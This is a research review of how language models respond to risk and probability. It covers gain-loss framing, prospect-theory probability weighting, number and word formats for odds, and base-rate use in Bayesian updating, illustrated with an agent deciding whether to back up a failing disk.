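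A model could sometimes open information cards before choosing. There were seven cards, with titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and the model could open at most two, three or four of them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the safe option with loss wording than with gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
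|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model showed a large gap, from 27 to 79 points. GPT-4.1, for example, always chose the safe option with gain wording but only 38% of the time with loss wording. All six gaps were smaller with a two-card limit. When the limit was four cards instead of two, the gap was smaller still in four models but larger in Qwen3 235B and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gap was then larger than it had been with no cards.

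Chandramouli and Gernand warn that the drop from no cards to two may have causes other than the information on the cards. The prompt format also changed, because a model answered in one step without cards but with them first requested cards and then chose in a second step. The cards also favor the safe option. In the outbreak problem, for example, they reveal that the risky program takes effect about two weeks late and has unknown side effects. The models already chose the safe option most of the time with gain wording, so arguments for it could close the gap just by making it more popular with loss wording. Some cards also mention people saved and others people not saved, which exposes the model to both kinds of wording.

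For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from a single case, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of that case, respectively, compared with at least 96.7% in every other case. The models may recognize the disease problem from their training data, or they may be reacting to the mention of death. Mandel's objection could also apply, because the gain version gives only the number of people saved. The gap with no cards also varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original text and two paraphrases that kept the same gain or loss framing.

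Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards each time. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording, a gap of 19 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The gap was −4 points when they opened two or three cards and 6 points when they opened four, but both estimates are too imprecise to show whether a meaningful gap remained.

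The student results can't show that reading more reduces the framing effect in people. The students chose how many cards to open. They always saw the outbreak and reserve fund scenarios first, in gain wording, then the storm and wildfire scenarios, in loss wording, and they opened fewer cards in the later scenarios. The 19-point gap may therefore partly reflect the topics or the students' fatigue.

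### How framing affects a model internally

These experiments record what models choose but not how the wording affects them internally. In *Framing Matters* (May 2026), Hwang, Kim and colleagues studied these internal effects, although their frames did not involve probabilities or gain-loss wording. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasize certain values, make consequences seem immediate or distant, or make the description more vivid. Their main tests used three small conversational models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, without step-by-step reasoning.

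Emphasizing values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while ordinary paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases. Some frames, however, changed the situation as well as its presentation. The time frames changed 79% of Llama's medical triage decisions, which is unsurprising because triage can reasonably depend on whether a patient will suffer harm now or in several months.

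Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each successive layer of processing into scores for the possible next words. They compared cases in which the new wording changed the decision with cases in which it did not. The difference between the two groups stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few, although it began somewhat earlier for the value frames. Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing acts mainly at a late stage, close to the decision.

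Some difference at the end was inevitable because the final layer produces the choice. The informative finding is how late the difference appears, but this is uncertain. The logit lens translates each layer only into output words, so it could miss an earlier change that the model represents in some other way.

Hwang and colleagues also altered the model's internal state directly. They identified the directions in which the time and vividness frames had shifted it, then removed those directions while the model decided. They combined this with two other changes meant to make the model rely on its own values. In Llama, the time frames changed 30% of decisions originally, 13% with all three changes, and 46% with only the other two. This is better evidence that the directions influence choices, at least in one small model. It remains unknown whether "60% chance of success" and "40% chance of failure"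 have similar effects inside a model.

### Why reasoning models change their advice but not their bets

GPT-5 changed its advice in a third of comparisons, yet Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were about equally consistent whether a simple gamble involved gains or losses. Ge's team tested GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both experiments and shows the same contrast. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are interpretation.

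The most likely explanation is that the advice prompts leave out the payoffs. In one of Ge and colleagues' gambles, the model chooses between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, so it can calculate that the gamble is worth 4,000 on average. The startup prompt doesn't give the amounts needed for this calculation. If success brought a profit of $8,000 and failure lost the $8,000 investment, a 60% chance of success would give an average gain of $1,600. If success brought a profit of only $2,000, the same chance would give an average loss of $2,000. The model has to fill in the missing amounts, and the wording may affect which amounts it assumes. "Positive financial outcome" might suggest a thriving company, while the loss version might suggest losing all of one's savings.

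The "uncertain" option probably contributes too. Ge and colleagues allowed only two answers, whereas the advice prompts allowed three, so a small shift could change the model's answer from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". "Uncertain" is also a sensible answer when a prompt omits the payoffs, so many cases may be close to the boundary between two answers. GPT-5 switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 1.47% of comparisons. That rate could be higher without the "uncertain" option, because the model would have to answer "yes" or "no" where it had answered "uncertain".

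The two experiments also define a loss differently. The advice study describes the same outcome in different words. Ge and colleagues change the outcomes themselves, turning an 80% chance of winning 5,000 into an 80% chance of losing 5,000, and a certain gain of 3,500 into a certain loss of 3,500. The better choice then switches from the gamble to the certain option, because a certain loss of 3,500 is smaller than an average loss of 4,000. They count a model as consistent if its choice also switches. A model could switch every time and still treat a 60% chance of success differently from a 40% chance of failure, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

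Two smaller differences may matter. The advice prompts imitate a user asking for help, and a model might reasonably take a user's focus on failure as a sign of reluctance. The answer format also put the recommendation before the explanation, so a model without private reasoning could not compare the two percentages first.

Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios come closer to a fair test because they describe the outcomes, reword them and allow only two answers. But Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, and in the scenarios with an exact chance, both options keep the same amount on average, so a calculation can't settle the choice. A more useful experiment would give a reasoning model scenarios in which one option is clearly better, with and without "uncertain" as a possible answer. If rewording changed the model's choices only when it could answer "uncertain", the extra answer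 would be responsible. If rewording changed them in neither case, the missing payoffs would be the better explanation for GPT-5's changes.

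## Do models weigh small and large probabilities evenly, and does the format matter?

An agent could give the same answer under every wording and still give a 5% risk as much weight as a 13% risk should get. Psychologists use the term *probability weighting* for cases where a probability influences a choice more or less than its numerical value warrants. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Someone who weighs probabilities evenly would value raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 5% as much as raising it from 45% to 50%.

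### The two functions of prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, is the best-known account of this pattern. It has two parts. The value function converts a gain or loss of x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^b for losses.

If a and b are below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. The weighting function converts a probability p into a decision weight:

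w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

A gamble's score is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. When g is 1, every weight equals its probability. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) lists the median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 for 25 graduate students. The estimates were 0.88 for a and b, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 (gains) and 0.69 (losses) for g.

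With g at 0.61, a 5% chance of a prize counts as about 13%. This is because 0.05^0.61 is about 0.161 and 0.95^0.61 is about 0.969, which add up to 1.130. Raising 1.130 to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.222, and 0.161 divided by 1.222 is 0.132. The same steps turn 90% into about 71%. The curve crosses over at about 34%, where the weight equals the probability.

The value and weighting functions can have opposite effects on a decision. Suppose someone with the 1992 medians is deciding whether to buy the $100 backup that prevents a $1,000 loss. Both options are losses, so λ multiplies both and cancels out. This person would buy the backup when w(p) is above (100/1,000)^0.88, or about 0.13. The value function alone would therefore raise the threshold from 10% to 13%. But with g at 0.69, a probability of 6.6% has a weight of 0.13, so this person would buy the backup for a disk with an 8% risk, paying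 $100 to avoid an expected loss of $80.

Papers define g differently, so their estimates are not always comparable. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a formula by the psychologist Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ), and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses a "log-odds linear" one, w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ). Both are often written with the symbol γ, which other papers use for g. With γ at 0.61 and δ at 1, they give noticeably different weights to large probabilities:

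| Formula | 5% counts as | 90% counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 13% | 71% |
| Prelec | 14% | 78% |
| Log-odds linear | 14% | 79% |

The second parameter, δ, moves the whole curve. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) describes it as optimism or pessimism, because it shifts weight towards or away from the larger prize. If a paper reports γ without naming its formula, readers can't tell how much weight a 90% chance gets.

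### Choices between stated odds

Ge and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models and people on simple gambles. Their 20 models comprise seven commercial or frontier models, seven open ones and six intermediate training versions of the open model Olmo 3. They also recruited 360 people in the United States. All of them chose between the same three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff (A, B) |
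|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33, 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000, 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options, the type of explanation they asked for, and whether the prompt gave the odds or a list of past payoffs, which made 324 questions per model. They then correlated each model's choice rates with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff, where 1 is a perfect match.

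The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.5, and their choices shifted with the order of the options, whether the choice was presented as a gain or a loss, and whether the model was asked for an explanation. Neither group closely resembled people, though the conversational models came closer than the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest match, with a correlation of 0.42.

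People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the higher average payoff. Ge and colleagues think this is probably because they selected gambles where people tend to depart from choosing the higher average. The low figure doesn't mean that people ignore payoffs in general. In the first pair, the "wrong" option's average payoff is also only 0.36 lower, a difference of about 1%.

People were less sensitive than conversational models to order and to gains versus losses. But the human figure is a choice rate for the whole group, so it may understate how inconsistent individuals are. If as many people switch from A to B as from B to A, the group's rate doesn't change.

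Most models' choices followed the higher average payoff more closely when the prompt requested a letter and a one-sentence explanation than when it requested a letter alone. Requesting a brief mathematical explanation instead often undid some of that gain, especially in conversational models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation than with a letter alone. The experiment did not control whether models explained before or after choosing, so it doesn't show that calculating first is harmful.

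### Does mathematical training make the difference?

Open models allow a more direct comparison because developers publish conversational and reasoning versions of the same family. The conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other conversational models, while the mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same split. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. Model size also affected behavior, though less consistently.

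The Olmo 3 training versions suggest that the split arises early, when the model learns from worked examples. Two later stages, in which it learns from preferences and from rewards for correct answers, had no systematic effect. However, the conversational 7B model started from the first-stage reasoning version and still ended up in the conversational group, so mathematical training evidently doesn't guarantee the behavior. Models with such training also tend to write out calculations before they answer, and these comparisons can't separate the lasting effect of the training from the effect of writing out the calculation.

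The study's main limitation is that its three pairs include no probability below 10% and none between 80% and 100%. People distort probabilities most in these ranges, and many forecasts of rare failures fall there. A model that chose correctly in all three pairs could still give far too much weight to a 1% risk.

### When a history replaces the odds

An agent may have to infer a probability from past outcomes. For example, instead of reporting "12%", a disk monitor could return a log showing which of 100 similar disks failed. People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues tested a version of this by listing 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, and they call the change in behavior the description-history gap.

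The gap between choices from stated odds and choices from a history of outcomes was modest for the leading reasoning models, though larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-R1. Conversational models changed much more. When given a history, they chose the option with the higher average payoff less often, which brought them closer to human choices. Most of the open reasoning models also changed sharply. People, by contrast, chose the option with the higher average payoff more often from a history than from stated odds.

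Some of the gap may be reasonable. An event with a 10% chance fails to appear in 12% of 20-item histories, and someone who sees no such event has good reason to think it is rarer than 10%. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, which fits this explanation and makes it unlikely that they simply struggled with longer prompts. Unlike a stated probability, a log requires an agent to estimate the probability before it can choose.

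### Does prospect theory describe models?

Published studies disagree on whether language models weigh probabilities evenly. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reports that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. But *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* found no probability weighting in GPT-4o, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the theory fits only some models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks models were given.

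Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the last with and without extended reasoning. In stories about business, sport and international crises, the models chose among a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same average payoff. In a championship game, the models took the safe option 89% of the time when the score was tied and the risky option 86% of the time when their team was behind. In a story about changing careers, they were instead more cautious when facing losses. Reasoning made no systematic difference.

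These results concern gains and losses, and Payne did not fit a weighting curve. The championship versions also describe different situations. A team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left may sensibly gamble, since a small certain improvement won't save it. When Payne rewrote the problems in mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 were always indifferent between the options. But o3's answers refer to a linear value function, apparently supplied by the problem. An agent with such a function has to be indifferent, so the disappearance of the effect is weaker evidence than it looks.

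Bini and colleagues asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the four main ones were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. On most of the six preference questions, the larger models often answered as people do. Answers were usually either rational or human-like, but all four main models gave some answers to the probability weighting question that were neither. The overall trend is therefore poor evidence that models weigh probabilities as people do.

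*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked GPT-4o to think step by step and state the sure amount it would accept in place of each of 56 gambles. The model's estimated weighting parameters for gains and losses were statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value that represents even weighting. In earlier results that the paper cites, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave small probabilities too little weight and large ones too much, the opposite of the human pattern. However, asking for an amount after step-by-step reasoning encourages the model to calculate each gamble's average payoff, which a model that answers directly may not do.

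To match human experiments that ask for quick, intuitive answers, Wang and colleagues instead switched reasoning off in five open models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. They used 35 pairs of lotteries and collected 256 answers to each. Prospect theory met their standards of fit for five of the seven models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 14B.

Together, these experiments suggest that models choose the option with the better average payoff when there is one and they are free to calculate it. When the averages tie or the prompt forbids the calculation, the story or the wording can determine the choice. That would explain why o3's choices changed with the framing even though it calculated the averages in about 85% of Payne's military scenarios.

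### Why the fitted numbers can mislead

A fitted g is the value that best reproduces a set of choices, but many other values may fit almost as well. Among the models that Ge and colleagues tested, for example, GPT-5.1 has an estimated g of 0.81 and Olmo-3-32B-Think has one of 1.16. Taken literally, these values mean that GPT-5.1 treats a 10% chance as about 14% and Olmo treats it as about 7%. GPT-5.1 would then exaggerate small probabilities and Olmo would understate them, yet the fits were nearly perfect for both models.

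This is because both sets of estimates predict the same choices. With a value exponent of 0.87 and a g of 0.81, the theory predicts A, A and B in the three gain pairs. It predicts the same with 1.33 and 1.16, and with both parameters at 1, which is simple averaging. In all three cases, the predicted choices flip in the loss pairs. All three settings therefore fit a model that always takes the higher average payoff equally well, and its g can't be recovered from these choices.

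If a model chooses A in every run, another 1,000 runs of the same gambles wouldn't show how close it was to choosing B. *Theory as data compression* makes the general point that a formula's flexibility depends on the set of gambles used to test it. One remedy is to add new gambles until the model's choice switches, to locate its threshold. Another is to leave the estimates uninterpreted, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does for loss aversion and for the difference between the gain and loss curves whenever the fitted theory predicts at least 98% of a model's choices.

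If a model picks at random, every value of g fits its choices equally badly. GPT-4.1's choices in the loss pairs were close to random in the same analysis, so its estimated g of 2.17 is weak evidence of how it weighs probabilities.

The estimates can depend as much on the equations as on the choices people make. In their main analysis, Ge and colleagues estimated a g of 0.79 for people. In a second version, which handled losses and randomness differently, the estimate fell to 0.13, although the two versions fit about equally well. At 0.13, the formula gives a 10% chance and an 80% chance almost the same weight, about 1% each, which is not a believable description of how people choose. The cause is probably the problem seen with the disk. When every outcome is a loss, λ only scales the difference between the options, so stronger loss aversion looks the same as more decisive choice.

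The estimates from Wang and colleagues should be read with similar caution. Among the five models that met their standards, g ranges from 0.58 for Mistral 7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-5 mini's estimate of 2.89 would mean that it treats a 5% chance as about 0.02%. It would then ignore almost any rare failure, and 35 lotteries under an instruction not to calculate are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

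### Gambles with words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the estimates change when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. They inferred what the words mean to a model from its choices, whereas Petridis and colleagues had asked models directly what "unlikely" means. A model chose between a prize with a stated percentage chance and the same prize with, for example, a "likely" chance. The researchers took the percentage at which the model chose each option half the time as its value for "likely". They did this for 14 expressions, then replaced each number in the original lotteries with the expression whose value for that model was closest.

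The models ranked the words in much the same order, and their attitude to the size of payoffs usually changed little after the replacement. Their estimated loss aversion and probability weighting changed more. The estimates changed for both models, though less for Qwen2.5 32B than for Mistral 7B.

The words matched the numerical probabilities only approximately. Each lottery needs two probabilities that add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the values of each pair of words. For example, if a model reads one word as 30% and the other as 90%, the rescaled odds are 25% and 75%, but there is no evidence that the model makes the same adjustment. Some choices may therefore have changed because the words conveyed different odds from the numbers. Because of this and the unstable estimates, the experiment is better evidence that replacing numbers with words is risky than of how the words affect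 a model's weighting of probabilities.

People also respond differently to probabilities given in words than to those given in numbers. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), participants priced lotteries. When a high chance of winning was given as a number, prices clustered around 150 pence, the lottery's average payoff. Prices were more spread out, with no such cluster, when the chance was given in words. The spread remained when the researchers reduced differences in how participants translated the words into numbers, so disagreement about meaning doesn't seem to be the full explanation.

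### 10%, 1 in 10 and 100 in 1,000

Equivalent numbers such as "10%" and "1 in 10" should be an easier case because they need no translation. The closest test on current models is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities. Four models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (imaginary points) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers estimated the sure amount at which each model was equally likely to choose either option, then repeated the test with 37 rewordings, one of which replaced "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". The models used their default reasoning settings.

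| Model | Largest shift across rewordings, in tokens | Variation with the same prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0.030 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.860 | 0.312 |

Rewording the prompt had almost no effect on three of the four models. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Part of its shift may be ordinary variation, since its answers also varied when the prompt stayed the same. The figures exclude the most variable fifth of the rewordings and don't separate changes in number format from other changes in phrasing, so a problem with one format could go unnoticed.

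Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the average payoff. In a separate test of 15 OpenAI models with built-in reasoning off, the full-size models' switching point rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. A model that follows the average and takes the sure amount in a tie would switch at about 9.5. Older models came closer to that point when they explained their thinking first or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, format should matter little when a model works out the average and more when it answers immediately.

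When the gambles were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the expected value at stakes of $10 but would give up about 8% of it for certainty at $10 million. Prospect theory would attribute this difference to how the model values money, because the odds stayed at 50%. Because no other odds were tested, the experiment doesn't show how these models treat a 2% or a 95% chance.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested number formats more directly, but in arithmetic problems with no risk involved. Five open models solved each problem in several equivalent forms. Writing 0.25 as 25% changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Writing decimals as fractions, such as 3/4 for 0.75, lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points in three versions of Qwen3.5 and in Mistral Small 4, all with reasoning off. GPT-OSS-20B, which used a low level of reasoning, showed no drop. Reasoning may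 have prevented one, but GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other models in training and design.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared models' decisions when the same low or high probability is written as "10%", "1 in 10" and "100 in 1,000". The fraction results suggest that small models that answer directly may have trouble with "1 in 10", while the results for 50% gambles suggest that the strongest models would mostly handle the change in format. The disk decision could test this, with risks of 8% and 12% written in each format.

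## Do models combine a forecast with the base rate correctly?

An agent can read a probability accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion if it misunderstands what the number measures. Many monitors only flag disks that look suspicious, without estimating the chance that a disk will fail. The agent has to work out that chance from the monitor's error rates and how common failures are.

Suppose 2% of a company's disks fail each month, and a detector flags 90% of the disks that are about to fail and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 disks, 20 are about to fail, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy disks. Only 18 of the 116 flagged disks will fail, so a flagged disk has about a 15.5% chance of failing. The 2% is the base rate, and the 15.5% is the posterior probability, which combines the base rate with the flag.

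Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities. If H is the event, E is the evidence and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

For the flagged disk, this is 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 0.155.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the flag, the odds of failure are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as common among failing disks as among healthy ones, so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 49. Those odds correspond to a probability of 9/58, which is again 15.5%.

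### Two opposite mistakes

An agent that ignores the base rate might see that the detector catches 90% of failing disks and conclude that a flagged disk has a 90% chance of failing. This mistake doesn't affect the decision to buy the $100 backup, because 90% and the correct 15.5% are both above the 10% threshold. But if the only available protection costs $500 and prevents the same $1,000 loss, the threshold is 50%, and the agent would pay $500 to avoid an expected loss of $155.

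The opposite mistake is to count the base rate twice. Suppose the tool has already applied Bayes' rule and reports a 15.5% chance of failure. If the agent adjusts again for the fact that only 2% of disks fail, it multiplies odds of 9 to 49 by 1 to 49. This gives odds of 9 to 2,401, or a probability of about 0.4%, so the agent skips a $100 backup that was worth buying.

To avoid both mistakes, an agent must know which kind of number the tool returns:

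| Tool's output for a flagged disk | What the number measures | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects 90% of failing disks" | How often failing disks get a flag | 15.5%, using the base rate and the false-alarm rate |
| "Correct for 90% of disks" | How often the detector is right about all disks | Unknown without more information |
| "90% chance of failure", from a program trained on equal numbers of failing and healthy disks | Posterior probability in a group with a 50% base rate | 15.5%, after replacing the 50% with 2% |
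| "15.5% chance of failure", from this company's records | Posterior probability in this group | 15.5%, with no adjustment |

Overall accuracy is especially misleading for rare events. A detector that never flagged anything would be correct for 98% of these disks.

Adjusting a posterior probability is sometimes right. If the tool's 15.5% assumes a 2% base rate but the disk comes from an old batch in which 10% fail each month, the agent should replace the 2% with 10%, so that it still uses only one base rate. This raises the chance of failure to 50% if the detector's error rates are the same for old disks.

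### Do people ignore base rates?

The best-known example is breast cancer screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Physicians have mistakenly given 80% as the answer.

Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper in which Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make predictions by representativeness instead of base rates. Later researchers disputed how such findings were obtained and how far they generalize. For example, people do better when a problem gives counts, such as 18 out of 116, than when it gives percentages.

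"Neglect" may also be too strong a word. In a classic experiment, participants read a description of someone drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged which profession the person had. Raising the share of one profession from 30% to 70% should multiply the odds by about 5.4, whatever the description says. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, combined results from several such experiments and found that the odds in people's average answers roughly doubled, which means people took the base rate into account, but not enough.

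### Textbook problems and stereotypes

Tests from 2023 that gave models the mammography problem are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are out of date and the problem is so common in textbooks that a correct answer may show only that a model has learned the solution. Li and Rui suggest that training on many worked probability problems lets models recognize the pattern, follow memorized steps and insert the new numbers. This would explain why the strongest of their 15 models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than people on problems that supplied every number.

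Li and Rui then removed some of the numbers. Their prompt described a group of 100 professors, either 75 or 25 of them in computer science and the rest in the humanities. The model read a description of one professor, Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. The prompt didn't say how well the description fitted each field, but the odds should still have been nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25, because the starting odds are 3 to 1 in one case and 1 to 3 in the other. The table shows the actual ratio between the odds in the two cases.

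| | Neutral description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.00 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3.00 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.00 | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| People (correct value 5.4) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Most models correctly repeated the base rate when the description was neutral, but almost ignored it when the description was stereotyped. GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when 75 of the 100 people were computer scientists, and 74% when 25 were. If 78% was right, the second answer should have been 28%. People's answers depended much less on the type of description than the models' did.

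None of these models is a reasoning model. Changing one word of the prompt, from "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability", could correct the error by making them work through Bayes' rule. More instruction helped less when the prompt gave no base rates. When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated the share of graduate students in agriculture and veterinary science at 2% to 4%, but when it was working out a posterior probability, its figure for the same share ranged from 10% to 30%. An agent's tools should therefore supply the base rate instead of relying on the model's estimate.

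Some problems make it hard to notice that a model has ignored the base rate. *DIAG* (2026), which covers methods for training models in mathematics, gives an example in which Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and Machine B makes 40%, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, the model in training ignored how much each machine produces and answered 5/8, or 62.5%, which is not far from the correct 5/7, or 71.4%. It also checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one, but a wrong answer would pass that check too. If A made only 1% of the items, the same method would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be about 1.7%. A test should use numbers like these, for which ignoring the base rate gives an answer far from the correct one.

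### Good posteriors and harsh judgments

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) reports five experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 48 conditions and over 5,000 trials. Both models were already old and answered in a fixed format that left no room for visible reasoning. The experiments repeat earlier ones with people, and Vitali and Banaji also reanalyzed the results of those earlier experiments.

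In one experiment, Vitali and Banaji told models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji applied Bayes' rule to the initial estimates and these percentages, then compared the results with the models' updated estimates. The two were close, and the models did about as well as people.

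This is weak evidence that the models use base rates well. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who does must be the doctor, so Bayes' rule gives 100% whatever the base rate. Even then, the models didn't always answer 100%. Claude did in all 210 sessions where it estimated the share of nurses first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated that share last.

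Vitali and Banaji also tested whether the models would approve of someone else who used base rates. The models solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, then answered some unrelated questions. Next they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who considered the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. In another experiment, the models could give Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude gave nothing when Person X considered the man more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents when Person X considered the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same amount in both cases.

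Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used base rates themselves. They acknowledge that a model might suspect Person X of prejudice, but argue that the contradiction remains because the same model had made an equivalent judgment in the same session.

The two judgments are not quite equivalent, however. Person X compared two people who had both performed surgery. If nurses never perform surgery, which is what the models almost always answered in the hospital experiment, both people must be doctors, so "equally likely" is correct and Person X is wrong. This could justify a low rating for accuracy, and perhaps for fairness. A clearer test would give Person X the same problem the model had solved, with numbers that make the base rate matter.

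### Do models update consistently with their own beliefs?

Vitali and Banaji compared each model's posterior probability with its own earlier estimates, not with real hospital figures. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale in July 2025, using a measure they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It concerns two possibilities, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence, x. For each case, they calculated how far the evidence should shift the model's odds and how far it did:

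expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

For example, c₁ and c₂ might be two candidates for a speaker's favorite author, Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and x might be the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." All the probabilities are those the model assigns to pieces of text. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 cases.

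Imran and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The correlation coefficient generally rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A high correlation doesn't mean the updates are the right size, because a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Every model moved too little on average, and those with published figures moved 30% to 48% as far as Bayes' rule requires.

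In the disk example, an agent that moved half as far would multiply the odds by three, the square root of nine. A flag would raise its estimate of the chance of failure from 2% to only about 6%, and it would skip the backup. However, Imran and colleagues suspect the small updates are connected with their evidence sentences, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities than to the names. Models may react more strongly to an ordinary detector flag.

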